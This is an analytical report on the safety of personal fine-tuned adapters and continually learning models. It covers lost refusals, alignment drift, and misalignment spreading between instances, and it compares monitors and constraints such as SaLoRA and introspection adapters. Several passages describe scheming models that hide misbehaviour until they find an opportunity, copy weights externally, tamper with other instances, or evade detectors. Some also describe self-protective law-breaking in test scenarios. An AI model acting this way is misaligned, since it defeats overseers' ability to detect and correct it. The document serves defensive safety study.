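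The voting experiment shows very little about dispositions. It scored final answers in mathematics, and a vote can cancel scattered wrong answers but not a habit that most adapters share. A rare habit would probably not appear at all. If 1 run in 10,000 produced it, the chance that any of the 198 adapters had it would be 2%. A user with one personal adapter also has no others to outvote it. The insecure-code experiments are more relevant evidence that dispositions can vary between runs, because their results differed between random seeds, though they involve far fewer runs.

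Another Mind Lab experiment comes closer to testing dispositions. It simulated a social network of 128, 256 or 512 people, using a small Qwen model with a separate rank-4 adapter for each person, trained on 80 old tweets. In the comparison condition, everyone shared the same model without adapters. With adapters, the standard deviation of opinions was 2.2 to 2.5 times as large among supporters in a debate and 1.3 to 2.0 times as large among sceptics. The simulated people with adapters also wrote original posts, while those without wrote none. Personal adapters can evidently give instances of one model different stances. However, the training was meant to produce these differences, and Mind Lab tested only one community, with one seed per condition.

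### When one bad model is enough

How much these probabilities matter depends on how harm grows with the number of bad models. The table assumes a million users and an average chance of one in a million that a run produces a bad model.

| | Independent adapters | Adapters with a possible shared flaw | One central model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected users affected | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 1% | 0.0001% |
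| Chance of at least ten | 0.00001% | 1% | 0.0001% |
| Average number affected, if any | 1.6 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Some harms grow roughly in proportion to the number of affected users. If a flattering assistant costs each affected user $1,000 in bad investments, the expected loss is $1,000 in every column. A provider might still prefer the independent adapters, since it could compensate one or two people but perhaps not a million.

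One bad model is enough to cause other harms, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or copying the shared model's weights to an outside computer. If any bad model were certain to cause such a disaster, independent adapters would be about 630,000 times as dangerous as the central model. With the shared flaw, adapters would still be about 10,000 times as dangerous.

That certainty is unrealistic, because a bad model also needs an opportunity. Let *s* be the chance that one bad model in one user's hands leads to disaster. The overall chances are then

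- independent adapters: 1 − *e*^(−*s*)
- central model: 0.000001 × (1 − *e*^(−1,000,000*s*))

Weakened refusals matter here mainly if the user wants to do serious harm. If 1 user in 10,000 does, and such a user always succeeds with a bad model, the chance of disaster is 0.01% with independent adapters and 0.0001% with the central model. The adapters are now only 100 times as dangerous, because a bad adapter will probably belong to someone harmless. If only 1 user in a million wants to do serious harm, the two chances are nearly equal. In practice, however, bad adapters and bad intentions would not be independent, because someone who wants a compliant adapter can deliberately train one on hostile data.

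A third kind of harm requires many bad models at once, such as sabotage of thousands of companies on the same day. Independent accidents would almost never produce enough of them, but a failure in the central run or a sufficiently severe flaw shared by the small runs could.

### Access, detection and withdrawal

A bad adapter can reach only what its user has connected to it. For most people that means email, files and perhaps a bank account, but a few users run power stations or government departments. A bad central model has access to all of this, and its developer may also use it internally to write code and run training. Limiting a personal assistant's access reduces *s* for each adapter, but the provider has to do it for every user whose access could cause serious harm.

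A central failure is usually noticed much sooner. Suppose a bad model does something visibly wrong once in every 10,000 weeks of use by one person. If a million users shared that model, the first incident would come after about 100 minutes on average. If only 100 users had bad adapters, it would take nearly two years, and with one bad adapter, 192 years. The total use before the first incident is the same in each case, so noticing a central failure sooner doesn't by itself mean less harm beforehand. But similar complaints about a central failure accumulate quickly, and the provider can then stop the harm for everyone. The owner of a single bad adapter might complain once and get no reply.

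This calculation assumes that incidents happen at random. A scheming model might avoid visible mistakes until it had a good opportunity, and with a central model every copy could be waiting at the same time. Independent failures are more likely to lead one model to act early and alone, which could warn the developer if anyone recognized the attempt.

Withdrawing a faulty model is easiest when the fault lies in a single adapter. The service can delete the adapter or restore an earlier version, and the user loses some personalization. Replacing a central model affects everyone but takes only one decision. A flaw in a model shared by a million adapters is harder to fix, because deleting the adapters doesn't remove it and they may not work with a replacement model. The provider could then have to retrain all of them.

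### Could bad instances act together?

Copies of one central model have the same weights. If the model had a hidden long-term goal, most copies would probably share it, and each could predict the others' behaviour by considering what it would do itself. The copies might then be able to coordinate with little or no communication. Shared weights don't guarantee coordination, though, because two copies that each cared only about their own user could have opposing aims.

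Bad adapters that arose independently would have much less basis for cooperation. If we expect only one or two among a million adapters, a bad adapter would usually have no partner, and any partner it did have would probably have a different goal. The 100 adapters in the shared-flaw example are more likely to resemble one another, but they would still have to identify each other and find a way to communicate.

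A misaligned instance might also make others misaligned. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (May 2026) argues that a model could start with mostly benign motives and acquire a harmful goal in rare situations, such as a very ambitious task in the real world. Tests before release could miss this because they would not include those situations. If the goal were long-term, the affected instance would have a reason to spread it to other instances, so that they would work towards the same end.

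A central model can therefore also fail in a few places before it fails everywhere. An affected instance might influence others through shared code, memory files or text on the internet. A more capable one might start an unauthorized copy inside the company and tamper with the prompts or servers of other instances. Redwood Research's example of accidental spread is the period when Grok, xAI's model, often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. Redwood also mentions updates during use as a more speculative way for problems to spread. With personal adapters, one user's assistant could write an email that another user's assistant reads and later trains on. If a service merged adapters, the problem could spread more directly.

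Suppose each bad instance converts *m* others on average. If *m* is below 1, a single initial case leads to an average of 1/(1 − *m*) cases, including itself. That is two cases if *m* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If *m* is above 1, the spread can continue until someone stops it or there are no instances left to convert. The independence of the starting failures would then offer little protection, since the spread could begin in any of a million adapters.

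In May 2026, Redwood Research considered this the most plausible near-term route to consistently hostile models. It still thought this quite unlikely for the systems of the time, because they were not reliable enough, stealthy enough or good enough at long-term planning. It expects the risk to grow as those abilities improve and as companies let models retain more between tasks.

### Drift in adapters that are kept

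Adapters that a service keeps and retrains could also go wrong gradually. Suppose 1% of good adapters turn bad each month, and a monthly test catches 90% of those but can never detect the rest. The provider would find and replace about 0.9% of its adapters each month. Undetected bad adapters would accumulate, growing from 0.1% of the total after one month to 2.4% after two years, even though the steady detection rate might make the problem look under control.

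*Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, 2025) calls a general version of this idea the *alignment drift hypothesis*. It holds that an AI system that starts out aligned, with the goals its developers intended, will generally become misaligned after enough successive changes. According to the hypothesis, this happens even if developers select for alignment at every change, as long as their tests are imperfect and stay the same.

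The main argument that random changes could make an aligned model secretly misaligned is that there may be far more ways to be secretly misaligned than aligned, so such changes would more often lead out of alignment than back into it. Clymer and colleagues point out that the model would also have to get there through small changes that don't make it worse at its work, because otherwise training would push it back. They add that secret misalignment is a very specific state, since most random changes would make a model misbehave openly. As far as they know, nobody has tested whether there really are more ways to be secretly misaligned than aligned.

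A simulation of how fast drift could happen starts with 10,000 aligned agents. Each agent has a fixed probability of becoming misaligned at any step, and a second number that determines whether a test would detect its misalignment. At every step, some agents drift, and the software removes those it can detect. It replaces them with new aligned agents whose characteristics are drawn from the current population.

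Alignment fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. For example, if the population lost 5 percentage points between steps 10 and 20, it would lose about 5 more between steps 20 and 40. The loss slows because agents that drift quickly tend to be caught early, and those that remain drift more slowly.

The result depended strongly on the starting population. In the first simulation, many agents had almost no tendency to drift, and the loss soon slowed. With a different starting distribution, finding such stable agents took longer, and more undetectable misalignment built up in the meantime. Clymer and colleagues therefore can't say whether drift would be too slow to matter or fast enough to be dangerous.

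This slowing might not happen with personal adapters. In the simulation, a replacement inherits its stability from surviving agents, but a service that deletes a bad adapter would normally train a new one from the shared model on the same user's history. If that history caused the drift, the new adapter would be just as likely to drift as the old one. The undetected share would then grow at a nearly constant rate, as in the monthly example, unless the provider changed its training method.

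A second toy model shows what can happen when developers train against a detector instead of only using it to remove bad models. Its loss rewards capability and the detector's reading of alignment, and sometimes pushes the model slightly towards misalignment. During training, the detector increasingly overstates the model's alignment. False alarms contribute because suppressing them lowers the loss. Real detections also contribute, because each one leads to a gradient step that slightly improves alignment but makes the detector less reliable. When Clymer and colleagues added a penalty for distorting the detector, alignment no longer fell to zero. Such a penalty could arise in a real model if the detector relied on internal features that the model also needed to perform its tasks.

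Evidence from real models is mixed. Clymer and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on harmless data undid safety training, and in which training models against lie detectors made the detectors less effective. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero was not trained to be harmless or honest, and its written reasoning still appears mostly benign. Most of the misalignment Clymer and colleagues have seen looks like a character from the original training text or a behaviour that reinforcement learning rewarded, rather than a goal that arose by chance.

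In a small experiment of their own, they trained Llama-3-70B on ordinary instructions that neither encouraged nor discouraged misalignment, then gave it email scenarios in which it could break the law to protect itself or gain power. Its behavior changed little. In GPT-4o-mini, misaligned choices became more common and then less common again, which steady drift would not explain.

Clymer and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents, and they expect it to be either inaccurate or harmless in practice. They are less sure about future systems that hide misalignment better and undergo many more changes. An adapter retrained nightly would change more than 1,000 times in three years.

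## How adapted models can be tested and limited

A provider normally tests its shared model before release. That test can reveal that the model already complies with harmful requests, and fixing this before release gives every adapted model a better starting point. But the test can't establish whether the model will still refuse such requests after forty training steps on a user's emails.

### Same answers, different reactions to training

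Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, separate these two properties with a pair of definitions. Let *O* be a set of forbidden question-and-answer pairs, such as a question about making a bomb together with working instructions. A model has *static alignment* if it never gives a forbidden answer to the matching question. *Post-update alignment* also depends on a set of training examples, *V*, and a single gradient step on them:

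*θ*₊ = *θ* − *α*∇*L*(*θ*; *V*)

A model has post-update alignment for *V* if it still gives no forbidden answer after this step, for any step size *α*. Since *α* can be zero, a model with post-update alignment also has static alignment.

Bakman and colleagues prove that, for any choice of *O* and *V* and under mild technical conditions, two models can answer every possible question alike, yet after one harmless update only one of them gives forbidden answers. No test made up only of questions can therefore certify post-update alignment, even with unlimited questions.

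Two models can give the same outputs but change differently after the same training step, because different weights can compute the same thing. Consider a tiny model that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Weights of 1 and 1 give the same output as weights of 10 and 0.1. But a gradient step changes each weight in proportion to the other, so a step that reduces the first model's overall multiplier from 1 to 0.998 reduces the second's from 1 to 0.900. Testing the models' outputs before the step would not reveal this difference, but inspecting their weights would.

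The proof shows that such models can exist, but Bakman and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training produces them. Their demonstrations use small language models that they altered on purpose. After one training step on 32 everyday instructions, the altered Llama-3.2-3B gave safe answers to only 9% of one set of harmful requests, down from 95%, while the unaltered version stayed at about 97%. When the step used mathematics problems instead, the altered model still answered 92% safely. A provider that tests a model after a trial update could therefore still get a reassuring result if it chose the wrong kind of data for the update.

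The unaltered models are a better guide to everyday risk. When they were trained on each of four sets of harmless data, Llama barely changed and Mistral-7B lost at most 7 percentage points on the same requests. The result for altered models matters more to a provider that builds its service on a model downloaded from someone else, because questioning the model isn't enough to rule out tampering.

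### How many clean runs are enough

A provider can also carry out adaptation runs before release and test the results. Suppose that it trains *n* adapters on realistic data, tests each one and finds no failures. If each run independently fails with probability *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

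(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If *n* training runs produce no bad adapters, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. A thousand clean runs give a bound of 0.3%, which would still allow 3,000 bad adapters among a million users. A bound of one in a million takes three million clean runs, three times the number needed to give every user an adapter. Tan and colleagues needed 7 seconds to 7 minutes per run for their personal adapters. At that rate, the training alone would keep one server busy for between eight months and 40 years.

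The rule also assumes that the test histories resemble real ones and that the test detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, the provider needs twice as many runs. If a scheming model can pass the test every time, a clean record is no evidence against scheming, however large *n* is.

Sampling works much better for common faults. If a flaw in the shared model or the training method causes 1 run in 10,000 to fail, a sample of 30,000 runs has a 95% chance of including at least one failure. A provider that had left the safety examples out of its training data would probably find out within a few dozen runs. Rare accidents that affect single users, however, would be too expensive to rule out by testing before release.

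### Simulated histories and forecasts

An adapter that a service keeps retraining is harder to sample, because each run depends on the ones before it. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that evaluators test *trajectories*, the paths a system's behaviour takes as it learns.

Before release, many copies of the system would go through long simulated histories in parallel. Evaluators could write the inputs, have simulated users react to the system's answers, or let the system choose what to do next. At intervals, the software would pause the learning, test the system's abilities, honesty and refusals, then resume it. The pause matters because a system that learns from its tests may learn to pass them instead of becoming safer, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns.

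The computation needed for the simulations doesn't grow with the number of users. Updating models weekly for a thousand simulated people over a year would take 52,000 runs. Testing each model monthly with 500 prompts would produce six million answers, or six per real user for a service with a million users. The provider would have to repeat this for each new shared model.

After release, the records of these simulations would serve as training data for a monitor. Each record contains the system's state, the interactions that followed and the behaviour the tests then measured. Given a real user's adapter, the monitor would forecast, for example, whether the adapted model's refusals are likely to fall below a set level within the next ten sessions. It would also include an uncertainty estimate with each forecast and flag interaction histories that look like deliberate manipulation.

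Pacchiardi and colleagues admit that such forecasts may fail for the same reason as long-range weather forecasts: small initial differences can grow quickly. If a 0.1% difference between two adapters doubled with every session, it would grow to about 100% after ten sessions. Measuring the starting state ten times as precisely would extend the forecast by only about three sessions.

Simulations can also miss outcomes altogether. A learning system may have several *attractors*, patterns of behaviour towards which many histories converge. All the simulated histories might lead to good behaviour while a rare sequence of inputs leads to a bad pattern, and a user who rewards that pattern can keep the system in it. Simulations can reveal bad attractors but can't prove that there are no others. Zhong's 60 self-reward runs, which turned one model into many different personalities, suggest that this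 is a practical concern for at least some kinds of training.

Pacchiardi and colleagues have not yet tried the method on models that update their weights, and they think the severity of these obstacles should be measured. In the meantime, they recommend that developers choose update methods with predictable results. One option is a *contractive* update rule, which brings slightly different states closer together with each step. Another is to stop a system from accumulating experience beyond the period for which forecasts are reliable.

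Simulated histories could work well for detecting a gradual loss of refusals. They would reveal a hidden goal only if it led to visible misbehaviour during the simulation, and a system that recognized the simulation might behave differently in it.

### Comparing a model before and after an update

Test-time training leaves little time for checks, because the user is waiting for an answer. Antonelli and colleagues designed a quick check that compares the model before and after a run without reading the training data. The provider keeps a private list of 100 harmful questions, each with the first words of a compliant answer. For each question, the software computes

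*Dᵢ* = *PPL*(before) − *PPL*(after)

where *PPL* is the perplexity of those first words. *Dᵢ* is positive if the run has made the start of a harmful answer more probable. The software then divides the average of these differences by their standard deviation:

*d* = mean(*D*) / sd(*D*)

It flags the run if *d* is above a threshold, which ranged from 0.56 to 0.91 for the four models in the study. If perplexity fell by 8 on average with a standard deviation of 10, *d* would be 0.8, which is above the threshold for three of the four models.

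The models had 1.5 to 8 billion weights. The check caught every run that used harmful examples and wrongly flagged at most 2% of the runs that used ordinary instructions or mathematics. But there were only 49 runs with harmful examples per model, so by the 3/*n* rule the check could still miss about 6% of such runs. Those examples were also chosen to break refusals, and Antonelli and colleagues did not test the check on the smaller, accidental losses that can follow training on a plain prompt.

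They also classified runs by their data rather than their effects, so a run on harmless instructions that set off the alarm would have counted as a false alarm even if it had weakened refusals. They expect that an attacker who knew or guessed the private questions could probably evade the check, and they leave tests of evasion to future work.

Even a 2% false alarm rate is a problem for a large service. At a million updates a week, it would produce 20,000 false alarms. If 100 of the updates were hostile, only about one alarm in 200 would be real. The service could automatically discard every flagged update, but it couldn't have a person investigate them all.

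The check requires two passes over 200 short texts, probably about 10,000 tokens per pass. When every run starts from the same shared model, the provider can compute the "before" half once for everyone. The provider should use the shared model as the reference for long-lived adapters too. If the software compared each version only with the previous one, fifty small updates could add up to a large loss without any single update exceeding the threshold.

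The check measures lost refusals. It would probably miss a hidden goal, because such a goal need not make the first words of a harmful answer more probable.

### Reading an adapter's weights

Because a service stores each adapter separately, it has an exact record of what training changed. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tried to judge adapters from that record without running the model. This approach requires almost no computation per user.

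Paul made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B. Some were trained normally on good answers, and others were trained on reversed human preferences, which made the model more harmful or less helpful. A simple classifier learned to tell the two groups apart by the size, shape and direction of the weight changes in each layer. It then classified all 11 test adapters correctly.

The healthy adapters were trained with a different method from the others, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognize the method. It also separated adapters trained on reversed harmlessness from those trained on reversed helpfulness, which differed only in their data, but that test had just five adapters. Paul made a third group by writing a direction straight into the weights, and the classifier rated all of them healthier than any adapter trained on reversed preferences. The third group's adapters also reduced the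 model to gibberish, so they are a poor guide to other methods. Paul did not test changes that arise by accident, which are the main concern with personal adapters.

The classifier also responded to change more than to harm. It gave nearly the maximum score to adapters with reversed helpfulness. Their harmful-compliance rate was 15%, not far above the 11% for healthy adapters. The rate was 27% for adapters with reversed harmlessness.

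Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, combine the weight record with monitoring during use. They split the change to each matrix into separate directions:

Δ*W* = Σ *σᵢuᵢvᵢ*ᵀ

Here *σᵢ* is the strength of a direction and *uᵢ* is the way it pushes the layer's output. The software tracks how closely the model's activations match the strongest directions, records the range for ordinary inputs, and flags any input outside that range. In nine set-ups, the models had a planted secret trigger that made them comply with harmful requests. The software flagged 93% to 100% of triggered inputs the first time it saw them, and falsely flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary ones.

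This method would be difficult to use with new users because they have supplied few inputs. The *n*th ordinary input has a 2/*n* chance of setting a new high or low in any one direction, so with *t* directions the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2*t*/*n*. A rank-8 adapter on two matrices in each of 32 layers has 512 directions, so guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of 1% would take about 100,000 ordinary inputs, or 14 years of use at 20 questions a day. The provider would instead have to run a set of public conversations through every adapter, as Zhong and Raghunathan did with their models.

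This method suits behaviour that appears rarely and suddenly. A goal that influenced most conversations would become part of the normal range.

A hidden trait can sometimes be read directly from the weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a "weight lens" that ranks candidate words by how strongly an adapter's changes promote them. The researchers applied it to the text-processing part of an image generator, after training had given 15 versions a hidden colour trait. The lens ranked the right colour first for 14 of them, even though the trait didn't appear in the images. However, the lens may miss traits that have no one-word name, such as a plan to behave well until the updates stop.

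### Making a model report what it learned

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, train a model to describe how it has been changed. They made hundreds of versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with a known planted behaviour, then trained one adapter that makes any of these versions describe its planted behaviour. The method fits personal adapters well because it works on many variants of one shared model. A provider could train the introspection adapter once, add it briefly to each user's model and ask some standard questions.

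The hardest test used 56 models that had hidden behaviours and were trained not to admit them. An AI investigator with ten guesses per model identified the behaviour 59% of the time with the introspection adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. The adapter was also tried five times on each of nine models secretly trained to answer harmful requests in code, and it exposed seven of them at least once.

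One test came closer to a hidden goal, using a model that had learned to exploit its grader's biases and conceal this. With the introspection adapter, the model revealed 16 of 52 related behaviours, up from 2 without it, but it never stated that it was trying to get a high score. An auditor might infer the goal from those 16 behaviours, but would have to read the reports closely for each suspicious adapter.

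The reports can also be wrong. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) found in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* that introspection adapters missed some of seven planted behaviours and consistently reported false ones instead. Their method detected all seven and roughly halved the rate of false reports, but it needs the data each model was trained on, which for a personal adapter could include the user's emails.

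When Shenoy and colleagues added two behaviours to a model after training the introspection adapter, the model reported them in 22% and 26% of answers. When the starting model already had the same behaviours, it reported them in only 8% and 10%. Such reports may therefore be less likely to reveal tendencies that a personal adapter inherits from the shared model than tendencies it creates.

### Training that protects refusals

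A provider can also restrict what an adapter may change. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, do this during training. Before the run, their software feeds the model about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers and finds the main directions, *U*, of each layer's output. It then blocks the adapter from adding anything in those directions:

output = *Wx* + *C*(*BA* − *B*₀*A*₀)*x*, where *C* = *I* − *UU*ᵀ

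*B*₀ and *A*₀ are the adapter's starting values, so the adapter changes nothing at first. Multiplying by *C* removes the part of the adapter's output that lies along *U*.

Training on harmless instruction data with ordinary LoRA raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B complied with from 0% to 24%, while SaLoRA raised it to 3.5%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 1.4% to 12% with LoRA and to 2.9% with SaLoRA. SaLoRA didn't noticeably reduce performance on common-sense questions. But the harmful test requests came from the same collection as the prompts that define *U*, so SaLoRA might not protect as well against less familiar requests.

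SaLoRA doubles the storage for each adapter and adds about seven minutes of preparation. The preparation is short compared with the study's three hours of training, but it takes as long as the slowest personal run that Tan and colleagues timed. A provider could compute *C* once for everyone, because it depends only on the shared model and the harmful prompts. The starting values, however, depend on the training data, so they would need more work for each user or task.

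Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, correct an adapter after training. They compare the shared model with the version that existed before its alignment training and treat the main directions of difference as safety-related. Each adapter then splits into four parts, according to whether its input and output sides lie within those directions. The software keeps the part that lies within them on both sides, and multiplies each of the others by

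*γ* = 1 / (1 + *E* / *E*ᵣₑ𝒻)

*E* is the squared size of the part, and *E*ᵣₑ𝒻 is the squared size of the protected part plus 5% of the adapter's total squared size. If the protected part makes up 20% of that total, *E*ᵣₑ𝒻 is 25% of it. A part that makes up 60% then shrinks to 29% of its strength, while one that makes up 5% keeps 83%.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained adapters on data in which 5% of the examples were unsafe. This raised Llama-3.2-3B's harmful-compliance rate from 2.7% to 60.6%, and the correction lowered it to 1.7%. The correction also lowered the model's instruction-following score from 83.0% to 79.2%, still well above the 73.6% it scored without an adapter. For Gemma-3-4B, the correction cut harmful compliance from 48.9% to 1.4% without lowering the instruction-following score. The software identified refusals by stock phrases, so it didn't check whether the other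 answers were harmful.

SaLoRA did much worse in the same study, with rates of 40.6% and 54.6%. The unsafe examples may explain part of the gap, since Li and colleagues had trained on harmless data. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues also gave SaLoRA only 64 safety examples instead of about 300. A provider can't assume either method's best result will hold for its own users.

CSULoRA requires some matrix calculations for each adapter but no further training. It also needs the model's weights from before alignment, which a provider using someone else's model may not have. The estimated directions may mix safety with everything else that alignment training changed. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues say the method gives no formal guarantee.

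Both methods protect refusals, but neither tests whether a model has a goal. If the shared model already had a goal, a correction that moves adapters closer to that model's alignment training could leave the goal unchanged.

### Limits, resets and rollback

The simplest restrictions don't depend on knowing what went wrong. If the software takes at most *k* plain gradient steps of size *η* and caps the length of each gradient at *c*, the weights can't move further than *kηc* from where they started. This limit is guaranteed and takes no extra work, but it doesn't limit how much the model's behaviour changes. In the altered models that Bakman and colleagues tested, one step was enough to change behaviour. Early stopping can work better, but it requires testing intermediate versions.

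The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests *drift bounds*, which would trigger a new evaluation whenever a model moved too far from the version that evaluators tested. It also suggests separating the parts of a model that encode safety from the parts that learn. Personal adapters leave the shared weights frozen, but this doesn't provide that separation, because the model's answer depends on the sum of the shared weights and the adapter. An adapter can therefore cancel a refusal without changing the shared weights.

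A reset removes everything that a run added, including a goal that nobody detected. In test-time training, it requires no extra work because the software normally discards the changes after each answer. Resetting a personal adapter also erases the user's personalization, and retraining on the same history may bring the problem back.

Rollback keeps more of the benefit, but undetected cases can still accumulate. With adapters of 8.4 megabytes, storing weekly versions for a year takes 437 megabytes per user, or 437 terabytes for a million users. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest an automatic switch that pauses or reverses learning when a monitor can no longer predict the system's behaviour.

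| Method | Lost refusals | Hidden goals | Cost per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated histories (Pacchiardi and colleagues) | Could detect a gradual loss | Only if they show in behaviour | A share of the simulations and a forecast |
| Before-and-after comparison (Antonelli and colleagues) | Detects hostile training | Unlikely to detect | One or two passes over 200 short texts |
| Weight classifier (Paul) | Detects some deliberate training | Untested | Almost nothing |
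| Watching weight directions (Zhong and Raghunathan) | Detects planted triggers | Untested | Calibration, then a check on every input |
| Introspection adapter (Shenoy and colleagues) | Detects some cases | Reveals symptoms, but missed the goal itself | Answers to some standard questions |
| SaLoRA (Li and colleagues) | Prevents much of the loss | No protection shown | Double storage and some preparation |
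| CSULoRA (Marchenko Breneur and colleagues) | Reverses much of the loss | No protection shown | Matrix calculations after each run |
| Reset | Restores the shared model's refusals | Removes new ones without detecting them | The personalization, if the adapter was meant to last |

### Who is responsible for a model that changes

In May 2026, Redwood Research examined whether the risk reports and system cards published with recent leading models covered misalignment that spreads after release. Only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos did so explicitly. Google DeepMind's document for Gemini 3.1 and xAI's for Grok 4.1 contained no substantive analysis of the risk of losing control. OpenAI's for GPT-5.5 included more relevant evidence, for example about monitoring, and Meta's for Muse Spark included an overall judgement on loss of control, but neither covered misalignment that spreads after release.

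Anthropic based its reassurance largely on Mythos's weakness at secret long-term planning. Redwood Research accepted this for the time being but did not expect the weakness to last. Redwood also found that the discussion had no visible effect on Anthropic's overall risk assessment. It recommended that the assessment cover how stable a model's motivations remain during use, instead of assuming that its motivations at release are representative. This recommendation matters even more for a model whose weights change for each user.

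Laws also tend to treat a model as a finished product. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, notes that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply some rules only to models whose training computation exceeds a threshold. Training computation becomes a poorer guide to what a model can do if the model keeps learning. A per-user update adds so little computation that it would hardly ever push a model over such a threshold, even if it removed every refusal. Audits before release also become less informative as the model changes, and rules for companies instead of models help less when the important changes happen after the company has finished its work.

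The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has provisions for systems that keep learning, but they apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. If the provider determined a change to the system and its performance in advance, and documented it for the first official assessment, the change doesn't count as a substantial modification and needs no new assessment. Providers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. A provider of personal adapters can settle the update procedure in advance, but it can't know what each user's data will do to performance, so it is doubtful how much of the change the exemption would cover. Most film-tagging or email assistants would fall outside these provisions.

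Liability is harder to assign. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that prevents its model from discriminating by race, and a software company that adapts the model for insurers. An insurance agent's use then gradually and unintentionally teaches the model to discriminate. The agent caused the change but cannot test for it, while the developer knows how to test but no longer controls the model. Wilf-Townsend sees a strong case against users who deliberately modify a model to break the law, but leaves the accidental case open. When a service updates adapters automatically, the provider chooses the update rule, stores the result and can run the checks, so the argument for holding the provider responsible is stronger than the argument for blaming a user who only answered emails.

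That argument weakens if the adapter stays on the user's phone, as in *Heirloom*, because the provider may never see it. Regulators could demand continuous monitoring of each person's model, but Wilf-Townsend warns that this would raise serious privacy concerns. A provider could still build a step limit, a constraint such as SaLoRA's, and a before-and-after check into the phone's software. These would work without sending the user's data to anyone. But the check's private questions would then be on the phone too, where a determined user could find them.
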